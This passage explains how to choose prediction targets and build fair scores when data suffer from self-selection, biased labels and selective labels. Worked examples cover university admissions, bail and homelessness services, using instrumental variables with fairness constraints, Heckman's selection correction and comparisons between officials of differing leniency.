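Predictions can also mislead if some people in the old data had received help. Suppose two kinds of student both have a 40 per cent risk of dropping out without tutoring, and the university has always tutored the first kind, which halves their risk. A model trained on the university's records will predict a risk of 20 per cent for the first kind and 40 per cent for the second. If the university then gives all the tutoring to the second kind, the first kind's risk will return to 40 per cent. To find the students who would do worst without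 tutoring, the university needs to predict their outcomes without tutoring.

### Tools that mix prediction and intervention

Liu and colleagues describe several institutions that used predicted risk to decide who should get an intervention. For a time, Cook County, Illinois, recommended supervised release, which there means electronic monitoring, for defendants with high risk scores. The scores predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or commit a new crime without supervision, but a high risk does not mean that supervision would reduce it.

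In the county's data, supervision seemed to prevent missed court dates slightly better among riskier defendants. But the estimated effect was larger for white defendants than for Black and Hispanic defendants, so people with the same score did not benefit equally. These estimates assume that judges had no unrecorded reasons for ordering supervision, which is doubtful because judges meet the defendants.

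An American programme predicted how long each unemployed person would claim benefits and required those with long predicted claims to attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier study which found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Better predictions of unemployment would not have helped the programme choose the people who would benefit most.

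Homelessness services in many American cities used a questionnaire called VI-SPDAT to decide who should get scarce housing. It measured how vulnerable people were, not how much a particular kind of housing would help them.

There can still be good reasons to help the people at greatest risk. A city may think the most vulnerable deserve housing first, even if others would benefit more. Effects are also harder to estimate than risks, and Athey and colleagues could compare policies reliably only because they had experimental data. Liu and colleagues add that prediction may be enough if the help works well for almost everyone who needs it. They suggest this could be true of large cash payments to people in Los Angeles who are about to become homeless.

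### When the label or the advantage is unfair

Separate cut-offs can correct a biased label only if the bias is the same for everyone in a group. If graders take 3 points off every public-school pupil's essay, the university can lower the cut-off for public-school applicants by 3 points. But if graders take 6 points off only those who write in a regional dialect, a dialect writer who deserves 74 will get 68 and rank below a classmate who deserves and gets 70. A model trained on these marks will learn the same order if its inputs reveal who writes in dialect, and any cut-off for public-school pupils that admits the stronger pupil will also admit the weaker one.

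College grades are also selective labels, because they exist only for students who went to college. The 2018 study is therefore better evidence about choosing among students like these than about applicants whom every college would have rejected.

Some people object to rewarding private schooling, even if the label is accurate, because parents can buy that schooling. A university that shares this objection has to decide which part of the 9-point gap to remove. It would need to lower the cut-off for public-school applicants by 4 points to offset only the effect of the schooling, or by all 9 if it also considers support at home an unfair advantage.

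The narrower adjustment requires a causal estimate, even if the university keeps the most accurate predictor and changes only the cut-off. The economists' argument applies to a university that cares how many people it admits from each group, but not to one that cares why the groups differ. The 4 points may also reflect things that private-school pupils really learned, in which case the adjustment will lead the university to turn away some applicants who know more than those it admits.

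### Which target fits which decision?

| What the institution wants to do | What it should estimate |
|---|---|
| Choose people who will do well, from applicants like earlier ones | The average outcome among people with the same inputs, including the full 9-point gap |
| Admit more people from a disadvantaged group | The same average, with separate cut-offs if the law allows them |
| Forecast results after a large change in who attends private school | The structural function, with any evidence about the new pupils' unrecorded characteristics |
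| Help those who would do worst without help | The outcome without the help |
| Help those who would gain most | The effect of the help |
| Stop rewarding private schooling but not other advantages | The structural function, which gives the 4 points to offset |
| Any of these, with a biased label | The true outcome, Y*, in place of the recorded one |

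## How can instrumental variables be combined with a fairness constraint?

A university that wants to stop rewarding private schooling needs to know that it adds only 4 points to a pupil's score, although private-school pupils average 9 points more. A lottery can reveal the smaller number. As before, suppose that every score follows the rule

Y = 50 + 4S + 10H,

where H is 1 for pupils with strong support at home, which nobody records. A private school has too few places and holds a lottery. Of the families who apply, 20 per cent will pay for a private school whatever happens, 40 per cent will use one only if they win, and 40 per cent will turn the place down. Strong support is most common in the first of these groups, at 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the second and 35 per cent in the third.

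Half of the applicants therefore have strong support, and because the winners are drawn at random, so do half of the winners and half of the losers. 60 per cent of winners and 20 per cent of losers attend a private school. Winners average 50 + 0.6 × 4 + 5 = 57.4 points and losers 50 + 0.2 × 4 + 5 = 55.8. Dividing the difference of 1.6 points by the difference in attendance, 0.4, gives 4 points, which is the effect of the school. If half the applicants win, comparing those who attended a private school with those who did not would give 6.5 points.

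A valid instrument must meet three conditions: relevance (winning the draw changes attendance), independence (winners and losers are alike before the draw) and exclusion (winning affects scores only through attendance).

Small violations of exclusion can matter a lot. If the losers were so disappointed that they scored 0.4 points lower, the difference would be 2 points and the estimate would be 5. If the lottery also raised attendance by only 4 percentage points instead of 40, the same 0.4 points would add 10 to the estimate. The university can use its data to check relevance and whether winners and losers had similar grades before the draw, but it has no comparable test of exclusion.

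### From one lottery to a whole score

An admissions score usually depends on more than the type of school. Centorrino and colleagues therefore start from the general model Y = f(Z, S) + U, with instruments W for which E[U | W] = 0. Averaging both sides among people with the same value of W gives

E[Y | W] = E[f(Z, S) | W],

which they write as K f = r. Here r is the average outcome at each value of the instrument. K is an operator, a rule that turns one function into another. It turns a score into the average score at each value of the instrument.

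In the lottery example, K f = r is just a pair of equations:

0.6 f(1) + 0.4 f(0) = 57.4
0.2 f(1) + 0.8 f(0) = 55.8

The solution is f(1) = 59 and f(0) = 55, a difference of 4 points. *Applied Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Estimation* (Horowitz, 2011) gives the general method for inputs and instruments that take only a few values, with one equation for each value of the instrument and one unknown for each value of the input.

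Continuous inputs such as family income are much harder to handle. Suppose the instrument is how far a family lives from a private school. Families at the same distance have many different incomes, so if the score rises and falls sharply with income, averaging over these families cancels most of that variation. To recover the variation, the university has to amplify the small effect it has on r, which also amplifies the sampling error.

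For example, suppose averaging preserves 80 per cent of the overall slope of f but only 1 per cent of a finer wiggle. If sampling error changes each part of r by 0.1 points, the slope will be wrong by 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 points and the wiggle by 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 points. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed. Horowitz shows that with continuous inputs and instruments, an arbitrarily small change in r can cause an arbitrarily large change in f.

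Horowitz illustrates this with 10,000 simulated observations and a straight-line function, which he writes as a sum of waves. Only the first four coefficients can be estimated with useful precision. The sixth has a size of about 0.011, but under his assumptions its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.056. He stresses that a better estimator would not help, because the data contain very little information about the finer waves.

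Ill-posedness also makes additional data less useful. In one standard case from Horowitz, the error of an ordinary flexible regression shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of observations, while the error with instruments shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/9). Halving the error therefore takes about 6 times as many observations without instruments and about 23 times as many with them.

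The usual remedy is regularisation, which accepts some bias in exchange for a more stable estimate. Darolles, Fan and colleagues (2011), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Regression*, used a version called Tikhonov regularisation, and *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026) still lists it among the traditional approaches. Centorrino and colleagues use it too. They choose the f that minimises

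‖r − K f‖² + α‖f‖²,

where ‖·‖ measures the size of a function and α is the strength of the penalty. The solution is

f_α = (αI + K\*K)⁻¹K\*r.

I is the operator that leaves a function unchanged. K\* is the counterpart of K that runs in the opposite direction. When K is a matrix of numbers, K\* is its transpose.

If averaging preserves a share σ of some part of f, Tikhonov regularisation multiplies the corresponding part of r by σ / (σ² + α) instead of by 1/σ. With α = 0.01, the slope in the example shrinks by less than 2 per cent, and the 10-point error in the wiggle falls to 0.1. But a real 5-point wiggle would also shrink, to 0.05 points, and the university would not notice it.

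### Three ways to make the score fair

Centorrino and colleagues write the fairness constraint as F f = 0, where F is an operator that measures unfairness. With two types of school, any score has the form

f(Z, S) = f₀(Z) + f₁(Z)S,

where f₁(Z) is the effect of private schooling for pupils with characteristics Z. For irrelevance in prediction, F picks out f₁, so a fair score has f₁ = 0. For statistical parity, F gives the difference between the average scores of the two groups.

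Both constraints are linear, so a weighted average of two fair scores is also fair. Linearity keeps the mathematics manageable but rules out requiring the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group. Centorrino and colleagues leave such constraints to future work.

They propose three estimators. The simplest is to estimate f_α and then replace it with the nearest fair score, P f_α, where P is the projection onto the set of fair scores. Alternatively, the university can consider only fair scores from the start and choose the one that best fits the equation K f = r. With K_F = KP, the solution is

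(αI + K_F\*K_F)⁻¹K_F\*r.

The last option is to allow some unfairness but penalise it by adding ρ‖F f‖² to the quantity that Tikhonov regularisation minimises. This gives

(αI + ρF\*F + K\*K)⁻¹K\*r.

If ρ is zero, the result is the unconstrained score f_α. As ρ grows, the result approaches the score obtained by solving within the fair set.

Projecting onto the fair set and solving within it can give very different scores. Suppose Z is the number of advanced courses a pupil takes, S indicates private-school attendance, and the structural function is 2Z + 4S plus a constant. The university has two independent lotteries as instruments, each with an even chance of winning. Winning the first leads pupils to take one more course on average and raises private-school attendance by 50 percentage points, so it adds 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 points. Winning the second raises attendance by 30 percentage points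 without affecting courses, so it adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points.

The university can recover both coefficients from these results. The second lottery shows that private schooling is worth 1.2 / 0.3 = 4 points. Subtracting 0.5 × 4 from the effect of the first lottery leaves 2 points for a course.

Now the university requires irrelevance in prediction. Projection deletes the 4 and keeps the 2, so the fair score is 2Z. Solving within the fair set instead finds the score bZ that best reproduces the effects of both lotteries. With such a score, the first lottery adds b points and the second adds nothing, so the best choice is b = 4. The coefficient on courses is 4 rather than 2 because it now includes part of the effect of private schooling.

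In general, if the structural function is βZ + γS, solving within the fair set gives a coefficient of β + Aγ on Z. A is the coefficient from regressing S on Z after replacing each with its prediction from the instruments. Here A = 0.5, so the coefficient on Z is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. This is the omitted-variable formula again, except that the university omits school type deliberately.

### An apparent mistake in the formula

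In their working paper, Centorrino and colleagues give β + Aγ as the coefficient that results from projection, which appears to be a mistake. Their projection matrix for irrelevance in prediction sets γ to zero and leaves β unchanged, so the coefficient should be β. Substituting the linear model into their separate formula for solving within the fair set does give β + Aγ. If projection gave the same coefficient, the two methods would always agree in this case, although Centorrino and colleagues argue that they generally differ.

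The confusion may arise because "nearest" can have more than one meaning. The projection matrix measures nearness by comparing coefficients. One could instead look for the score without S that is closest, on average, to the scores people would have received. That score is E[f | Z], which is 2Z + 4E[S | Z] in the example. If private-school pupils take more courses, the weight on courses would again include some of the effect of private schooling. The paper uses this second kind of projection to explain when the two methods coincide. A university that wants to reward courses only for what they add should compare coefficients.

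However, comparing coefficients causes a problem under statistical parity. Suppose private-school pupils take one more advanced course than public-school pupils on average. The unconstrained score then favours private-school pupils by 2 + 4 = 6 points. The smallest change in the two coefficients that closes this gap is to subtract 3 from each, so the score becomes −Z + S, and pupils lose a point for every advanced course they take.

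The result also depends on the units. If the university counted courses in tens, the same procedure would give pupils about 1.9 points per course and subtract 1.9 points for private schooling. Solving within the fair set avoids this problem, apart from a small effect of the Tikhonov penalty.

### The price of fairness

Centorrino and colleagues define the price of fairness as the distance between the structural function and its fair version. The price is zero only if the structural function is already fair. In the table, the squared change in coefficients measures this distance for each score in the example. The last column shows each score's sum of squared errors in reproducing the effects of the two lotteries. The Tikhonov penalty is zero throughout.

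| Score | Points per course | Points for private school | Average gap between school types | Squared change in coefficients | Squared error in lottery effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevance, projected | 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 5.4 |
| Irrelevance, solved within the fair set | 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Irrelevance, penalised with ρ = 0.09 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |
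| Parity, projected | −1 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 21.1 |
| Parity, solved within the fair set | 4.8 | −4.8 | 0 | 85.8 | 9.5 |

Projection gives a smaller loss by the first measure and solving within the fair set gives a smaller loss by the second, because each method minimises a different distance. So a claim that fairness causes a small or large loss means little unless the measure is specified.

This difficulty does not arise in ordinary regression. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, point out that under squared error, a fair score's extra error relative to the best prediction equals its average squared distance from that prediction. Finding the best prediction first and then projecting it onto the set of fair scores therefore gives the most accurate fair score.

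Their version of parity requires the distribution of scores to be the same in every group. To achieve it, the university finds an applicant's percentile within her own group, looks up the score at that percentile in each group, and gives her the average of those scores, weighted by group size. If private-school pupils have predictions 9 points higher at every percentile and the groups are equally large, every private-school pupil loses 4.5 points and every public-school pupil gains 4.5. This adds 4.5² = 20.25 to the mean squared error, which would more than double the error of 18.5 in the earlier forecasting example.

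*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) extends the approach to other measures of error, such as those used to predict a median. But these methods do not use instruments and start from the prediction, with its 9-point gap, so they suit a university that wants an accurate forecast and equal scores rather than one that wants to remove only the effect of the school.

### How much unfairness to allow

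The penalised estimator lets an institution choose something between the unconstrained score and a completely fair one. Centorrino and colleagues suggest choosing the ρ that minimises

‖f_ρ − f_α‖² + κ‖F f_ρ‖²,

where f_ρ is the penalised score. The first term is the price of fairness and the second is the unfairness that remains. κ is the weight that the decision-maker gives to fairness. (They use a different letter.)

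In the example with irrelevance in prediction, κ = 1 reduces the points for private schooling from 4 to 2.2 and raises the points per course from 2 to 2.9. With κ = 2, the points are 1.5 for private schooling and 3.2 per course. No finite weight κ reduces the points for private schooling to zero.

The formula makes the trade-off explicit but does not determine the weight κ, which Centorrino and colleagues call subjective. Setting κ = 1 treats a one-point change in the coefficient on courses as just as bad as one point of remaining reward for private schooling, so it is not a neutral choice. They suggest an institution could choose κ better if it knew the economic value of fairness.

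They also prove that the distance from the unconstrained score is at most proportional to ρ/α². This bound helps little in choosing ρ, because it keeps growing with ρ, whereas the squared distance under irrelevance in the example never exceeds 20, however large the penalty.

### The simulation

Centorrino and colleagues tested the three estimators on 1,000 simulated people. The structural function was 3Z² for group 0 and 3Z² + 1 − 5Z³ for group 1, with Z between −1 and 1. At Z = −0.5, the true scores are about 0.8 in group 0 and 2.4 in group 1, while at Z = 0.8 they are about 1.9 and 0.4. The function therefore violates both definitions of fairness, and which group scores higher depends on Z. The unobserved factor U affected both Z and the outcome, so a regression would have been biased.

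Under statistical parity, solving within the fair set worked best. It gave predicted scores a very similar distribution in each group, although the constraint concerned only the averages. Projection also equalised the averages, but it did so by penalising members of group 1 with low values of Z, and the distributions remained quite different. In the linear example, pupils who took advanced courses were similarly penalised to offset a difference between group averages.

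Projection seemed to do best under irrelevance in prediction. Centorrino and colleagues warn that this may be because Z had a similar distribution in both groups. If the distributions had differed more, a score that ignored S could still have favoured one group through Z, as the score 2Z does in the linear example. The penalised estimator fell between the unconstrained score and the completely fair scores.

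The simulation shows that the choice of method can matter as much as the choice of definition. It does not establish which method is generally better, because Centorrino and colleagues use only one structural function and one sample size, and they plot the results without reporting average errors over repeated samples. They also do not apply the estimators to real data.

### When there are too few instruments

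The simulation and the detailed estimation method both assume that S is exogenous, as gender and race are in the paper's examples, and that only Z is endogenous. School type violates this assumption because families choose it for unrecorded reasons. Centorrino and colleagues say the method extends easily to an endogenous S. The formulas carry over, but the university then needs instruments that shift school type and the other endogenous inputs separately.

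A single lottery is not enough to identify the scores. If grades are either high or low, there are four unknown scores, one for each combination of grade and school type, but a lottery that people either win or lose provides only two equations. Horowitz shows that an instrument with two values cannot identify a function of an input with more than two values without further assumptions. One could assume that the function is a straight line, as many studies do, but could not use the data to test that assumption.

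The problem is smaller if Z is exogenous. The university could then repeat the lottery calculation at each value of Z, if there were enough applicants. This might be reasonable for family income measured before the draw, but it would not work for grades earned afterwards, because the school may have affected them.

Sufficiently informative instruments satisfy a condition called completeness, which means that no two different scores imply the same averages at every value of W. Babii and Florens (2017), in *Is Completeness Necessary?*, note that earlier research showed this condition cannot be tested in such models. They prove that regularised estimators still converge without it, but to the best approximation that the instruments allow, which is only sometimes the true function.

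Suppose the university in the linear example has only the first lottery. It knows that the effect of one course plus half the effect of private schooling is 4 points, but it cannot separate the two effects. Tikhonov regularisation with a very small penalty will choose the smallest coefficients that fit, which are 3.2 for a course and 1.6 for private schooling. The true values are 2 and 4. If the university then projects the score to satisfy irrelevance in prediction, the squared price of fairness will appear to be 1.6², or about 2.6, when it is 4², or 16.

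Solving within the fair set would still give 4 points per course, because omitting school type leaves only one unknown. A fair score may therefore look precise even when the data cannot separate the effect of the courses from that of the school.

Even with two instruments, small errors can change the estimates greatly if both instruments nearly always shift courses and schooling together. If the second lottery raised attendance by only 3 percentage points, it would add 0.12 points to scores, and an error of 0.12 points in either direction in measuring that gain would change the estimated effect of private schooling from 4 points to 0 or 8.

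Good instruments for people's earlier choices are rare. Courts and lenders sometimes assign cases to officials at random, but random assignment provides an instrument for the official's decision, not for the school or occupation the defendant or applicant chose years before.

### Learning the correction from a few fair scores

Brotto, Loubes and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Models by Using Weakly Supervised Learning*, propose a method that needs no instruments. They consider an institution that cannot retrain its existing algorithm, and they treat each score Y as the sum of a fair score and a bias that depends on the person's characteristics. The method is meant for continuous sensitive attributes, such as age or financial status, where there are no separate groups to compare.

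The institution needs to know the fair scores of a few people and the distribution of fair scores in the whole population. In the proposal, specialists supply both. A neural network then learns to turn smoothed versions of the biased scores into corrected ones. The training minimises

Σ (fair score − corrected score)² + λ × distance between the two distributions,

where the sum includes only the people whose fair scores are known. The distance is roughly how far one would have to move the corrected scores, on average, to give them the right distribution.

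The network needs each applicant's fair score as well as the distribution of fair scores, because it can match the distribution and still give the scores to the wrong people. If three applicants deserve 50, 60 and 70, a network that gives them 70, 60 and 50 matches the distribution exactly. This error occurred in some of the experiments.

Brotto and colleagues tested this on simulated populations of 10,000 people with two sensitive attributes. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over ten runs. The test data were a slightly shifted version of the training data.

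| People with known fair scores | Error in training data | Error in test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.909 |
| 0.2% | 0.276 | 0.642 |
| 0.4% | 0.115 | 0.506 |
| 0.6% | 0.054 | 0.338 |
| 0.8% | 0.013 | 0.375 |
| 1.0% | 0.009 | 0.321 |

Knowing the fair scores of 100 people reduced the error by almost 99 per cent in the training data and by about 65 per cent in the test data. Most of the improvement in the test data came with the first 60 people.

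In a simpler simulation with one sensitive attribute, Brotto and colleagues compared the network with instrumental variables. Two instruments gave a poor estimate and 10 or 25 gave much better ones, but the network was more accurate than all of them, even without any individual fair scores. This is weak evidence against instruments, because only the network had the exact distribution of the right answers. The paper also does not explain how the simulated instruments were related to the sensitive attribute. If that relationship was weak, the instruments were unlikely to work.

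To get the information the method needs about biased marking, a university could ask several examiners to re-mark 100 randomly chosen essays without knowing who wrote them. The new marks would provide fair scores for those essays and a rough estimate of how fair scores are distributed overall. Brotto and colleagues calculated this distribution from everyone's true scores, so their experiments do not show how well the method works with a rough estimate.

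Self-selection is harder to correct in this way. An examiner can judge what an essay deserves, but not what its author would have written after seven years at a different school. The method therefore seems better suited to label bias. It also depends on the specialists being impartial, since a network trained on their scores will learn any prejudice they share.

A small sample is enough only if the bias changes gradually from one kind of person to the next, because the network has to guess other people's fair scores from those of similar people in the sample. Brotto and colleagues acknowledge that functions with sudden jumps could require much more data. If graders marked down only speakers of one dialect, and 2 per cent of applicants spoke it, a random sample of 100 essays would include about two of theirs.

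## How can the outcomes of rejected people be estimated?

A university that predicts first-year marks has no marks for the applicants it rejected. It can estimate those marks by giving more weight to the admitted students who most resemble the rejected applicants. This works only if admissions officers relied on recorded inputs alone and admitted some applicants with every kind of record, a condition called overlap. The exact results in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* rely on the same two conditions.

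Weighting cannot correct for what officers noticed in an interview but did not record. The best-known correction relies on an assumption about how these unrecorded impressions are distributed. Another approach compares officials who would have made different decisions about the same person.

### Heckman's two steps

The economist James Heckman, whose work on this problem won him a Nobel Prize, used one equation for the decision and another for the outcome. The selection equation describes who gets in:

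D = 1 if k(Z, S, W) + η > 0.

Here k is a weighted sum of recorded characteristics, including a variable W that affects acceptance but not the outcome. η is everything else that swayed the officers, such as the interview. The outcome equation is

Y* = f(Z, S) + U.

If the interview reveals something about how well an applicant will do, η and U are correlated. Heckman assumed that they follow a joint normal distribution and that η has a standard deviation of 1.

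The university admits only people whose η is above −k. Among them, the average η is

λ(k) = φ(k) / Φ(k),

where Φ(k) is the probability of admission and φ(k) is the height of the normal curve at k. This is the inverse Mills ratio. It is large for applicants who looked unlikely to get in, because those who did must have impressed someone. If U has standard deviation σ and its correlation with η is ρ, then

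E[Y | Z, S, W, D = 1] = f(Z, S) + ρσλ(k).

The university first estimates k from the records of all applicants, including the rejected ones. It then regresses the admitted students' marks on the usual inputs and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the university uses the remaining coefficients to predict marks for everyone.

Suppose applicants' marks would equal their school grades on average, and ρσ is 5 points.

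| School grade | Chance of admission | λ | Average mark if everyone got in | Average mark of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 1.75 | 60 | 68.8 |
| 70 | 50% | 0.80 | 70 | 74.0 |
| 80 | 90% | 0.19 | 80 | 81.0 |

An ordinary regression on the admitted students would predict only about 12 more marks for 20 more grade points. It would overestimate the marks of applicants with a grade of 60 by almost 9 points.

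### Why the correction needs another variable

Without W, the university would find it hard to separate the effect of grades from the effect of selection, because λ falls as grades rise. The only sign of selection in the table is a slight curve. Admitted students with a grade of 70 average 0.9 points below the midpoint between the other two groups' averages. The normal distribution predicts this dip, but a slight curve in the true relationship between grades and marks could also produce it.

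Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, explain that λ is roughly linear over a wide range, so it is hard to distinguish from the other inputs in the second step. They cite a simulation in which Heckman's method without a valid W did worse than an ordinary regression on the selected people.

Now suppose a new hall of residence lets the university admit more people one year, and the chance of admission for applicants with a grade of 60 rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The average mark of those admitted falls from 68.8 to 64.0, while λ falls from 1.75 to 0.80. Dividing the drop in marks by the drop in λ gives ρσ = 5. Subtracting 5 × 1.75 from 68.8 then gives 60, the correct average for all applicants with that grade. This method works only if the hall has no effect on marks and similar people apply in both years.

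Such variables are rare. Mai and Wu propose an algorithm that chooses which recorded variables to leave out of the outcome equation. With 20 candidates there are more than a million combinations, so the algorithm learns which ones are promising instead of trying them all. It searches for a combination that predicts well among the selected people and implies a plausible correlation between η and U.

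In their experiments, this predicted better than the alternatives they tried. But good predictions among selected people cannot prove that a variable has no effect on the outcome. If admitted applicants with weak grades all gave brilliant interviews, grades might seem to have no effect on the outcome among admitted students, even though they mattered for applicants in general.

### Adding a fairness constraint

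Du, Wu and Tong (2021), in *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias*, combine Heckman's correction with a fairness constraint. They point out that a regression can be fair among admitted students but unfair among all applicants, which is also the problem with the cut-offs that Kallus and Zhou studied. Their method adds λ to the inputs and minimises the squared error subject to the constraint. The constraint can require either that the average prediction be the same in both groups or that the mean squared error be the same, so that the model is equally accurate for both.

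The first constraint has an explicit solution. Let X be the table of inputs for the admitted students, including λ, let y be their outcomes, and let d be the difference between the two groups' average inputs. The coefficients are

(XᵀX)⁻¹(Xᵀy − μd),

where μ is the number that makes the average predictions equal. If μ is zero, the result is Heckman's ordinary second step.

This formula is flawed because d covers only people with recorded outcomes. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups have a grade of 60 and half have 80, and the university admitted everyone from group 0 but only those with 80 from group 1. If the score is the grade, admitted students average 70 in group 0 and 80 in group 1. Equalising these averages would penalise group 1, although the applicants in both groups average 70. The university could avoid this by averaging the corrected scores of all applicants, since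 it knows the rejected applicants' inputs too.

Du and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with no missing outcomes, covering crime rates in 1,994 American communities, the grades of 2,700 law students and the risk scores of 4,397 defendants in Florida. They hid about 30 per cent of the outcomes in the training data and measured accuracy and fairness on separate test data.

In the crime data, Heckman's correction reduced the mean squared error from 0.0923 to 0.0553. In the Florida data, the two groups' mean squared errors differed by 0.0612 when the model had the equal-accuracy constraint but no correction, and by 0.0162 when the correction was added. The corrected models were about as fair on the test data as on the training data, so the weakness in the formula had little effect here. When the researchers hid more of the crime data, up to 40 per cent, the uncorrected model became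 less accurate and less fair, while the corrected model hardly changed.

However, Du and colleagues hid the outcomes according to recorded characteristics, for example by keeping the grades of law students born after 1950 and hiding the rest. A harder test would use the decisions of an officer who responds to unrecorded information. They also acknowledge that Heckman's estimates are sensitive to the assumed distribution of the errors.

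### Officials of differing leniency

The official who handles a case can serve as W if cases are assigned at random. A lenient judge might have released a defendant whom a strict judge detained. But the exclusion condition can fail, for example if lenient judges also order closer supervision, which might change how the same defendant behaves.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses differences in leniency to compare algorithms with human decision-makers, a method called contraction. Suppose two judges each see 100 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court date, and the stricter judge releases 80, of whom 12 do.

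The researcher uses the algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and removes the 10 riskiest. If 8 of those 10 missed their court date, that leaves 10 missed dates among the other 80. The algorithm would have prevented two more missed court dates than the stricter judge did, at the same release rate. The researcher doesn't have to guess how detained people would have behaved, because the algorithm releases only people whom the lenient judge also released.

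Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied the approach to bail decisions. Contraction can show that an algorithm would improve on a strict judge, but it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the lenient judge had detained. The lenient judge also made the first 10 detentions in the example, perhaps using information the algorithm lacks, so the result reflects the decisions of both the judge and the algorithm.

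### A formula for the missing outcomes

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, go further and use the officials to estimate the success rate of everyone, including those rejected. For people with the same recorded inputs, their formula is

P(Y* = 1) = Cov(DY, W) / Cov(D, W).

Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, and DY again counts rejected applicants as failures. With two officials, the formula becomes

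(E[DY | W = 1] − E[DY | W = 0]) / (E[D | W = 1] − E[D | W = 0]).

The calculation is the same as for the lottery, but it compares officials instead of the results of a draw. If a lenient official accepts 30 more of every 100 applicants than a stricter one and has 18 more successes, the estimated success rate of the additional people accepted is 18 / 30, or 60 per cent.

The difficulty is that the 18 successes come from the additional 30 people, who may not be typical. An equation in the proof by Chen and colleagues shows what the formula averages:

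Cov(DY, W) = E[P(Y* = 1 | U) × Cov(D, W | U)].

Each kind of applicant counts in proportion to how much the choice of official changes her chance of acceptance. Applicants whom every official would accept do not count at all. The result is correct for the whole group only if this weight is unrelated to the chance of success:

Cov(Cov(D, W | U), P(Y* = 1 | U)) = 0.

Chen and colleagues call this condition "no unmeasured common effect modifiers" and prove that the formula is correct if and only if the condition holds. It holds, for instance, if the records contain everything that helps predict the outcome, or if the unrecorded factors that influence officials are unrelated to the unrecorded factors that affect success.

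It also holds if the more lenient officer raises everyone's chance of acceptance by the same amount. Suppose half the applicants are strong and half are weak, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, as in the interview example. A strict officer accepts 60 per cent of the strong applicants and 20 per cent of the weak ones, while a lenient officer accepts 90 and 50 per cent. Of every 100 applicants, the strict officer accepts 40, of whom 28 succeed, and the lenient officer accepts 70, of whom 46 succeed. The formula gives (46 − 28) / (70 − 40) = 0.6, which is the true success rate among all applicants.

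### Two officers and the interview example

Real officers are more likely to differ in how good an applicant has to be to get accepted. In the interview example, the officer accepted only the strong applicants from group 1. Suppose a lenient colleague accepts everyone, and each applicant is randomly assigned to one of the two officers.

| Applicants in group 1 | Share of group | Strict officer accepts | Lenient officer accepts | Success rate |
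|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | All | All | 0.8 |
| Weak | 50% | None | All | 0.4 |

Of all the applicants he sees, the strict officer accepts 0.5, and 0.4 are both accepted and successful. For the lenient officer the figures are 1 and 0.6. The formula gives

(0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

But the group's true success rate is 0.6. The formula gives the success rate of the weak applicants, because they are the only ones whose acceptance depends on which officer decides.

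W is a valid instrument because the assignment is random, the officers differ in leniency, and they affect success only through acceptance. But the condition about effect modifiers fails, because strength raises an applicant's chance of success and also removes the officer's influence on whether she gets in.

Here the correction makes the estimate worse. If each officer sees half the applicants, the success rate among everyone they accept is about 0.67, which is 0.07 too high, whereas the formula's estimate is 0.2 too low. A university that used the formula with a cut-off of one half would reject all of group 1, although most of them would succeed.

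### Extending the line to full acceptance

The lenient officer accepts everyone, and applicants are assigned to her at random, so her students are a representative sample of the group. Their success rate in her records, 0.6, is therefore the right estimate for the whole group.

The officers can be plotted on a graph with acceptance rate on the horizontal axis and the share of all applicants who are both accepted and successful on the vertical axis. The strict officer is at (0.5, 0.4) and the lenient one is at (1, 0.6). The formula gives the slope of the line between them, which is the success rate of the applicants at the margin. The average success rate for the whole group is the height of the line where the acceptance rate is 1.

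Even the most lenient official usually rejects some people, so a researcher has to extend the line to full acceptance. Suppose the lenient officer accepts all the strong applicants and 60 per cent of the weak ones. Her acceptance rate is 0.8, and the share of all her applicants who are accepted and succeed is 0.52. The slope is still 0.4, so the line reaches 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.6 at full acceptance. Economists have used this kind of extrapolation to build a non-discriminatory algorithm from New York bail records.

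The answer is right because the people she rejects are just like the weak applicants she accepts. If the rejected people were weaker, with a success rate of 0.1, the true rate for the group would be 0.54, but the records would be the same. The next table compares the estimates in these two cases and in the earlier case, where the lenient officer accepts 30 percentage points more of each kind of applicant. The Heckman column applies his correction to the officers' success rates, and each officer sees half the applicants.

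| How the lenient officer differs | Uncorrected | Heckman | Covariance formula | Extended line | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also accepts 60% of the weak | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Same records, but those she rejects are weaker still | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Accepts 30 points more of each kind | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Heckman's correction gives too low an estimate in the first row because it assumes a normal distribution, which implies that applicants get steadily weaker towards the bottom, whereas here they are all equally weak below a certain point. In the second row, where quality keeps falling, the estimate is almost right.

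The university cannot choose between these methods from two officers' records, because the first two rows have the same records but different true rates. Records from more officers would help. If the points for ten officers lie on a curve that flattens as acceptance rises, the marginal applicants are getting weaker, and the researcher can extend the curve instead of a straight line. The researcher must still guess the outcomes of applicants whom even the most lenient officer rejects, but there are few of them if she accepts nearly everyone.

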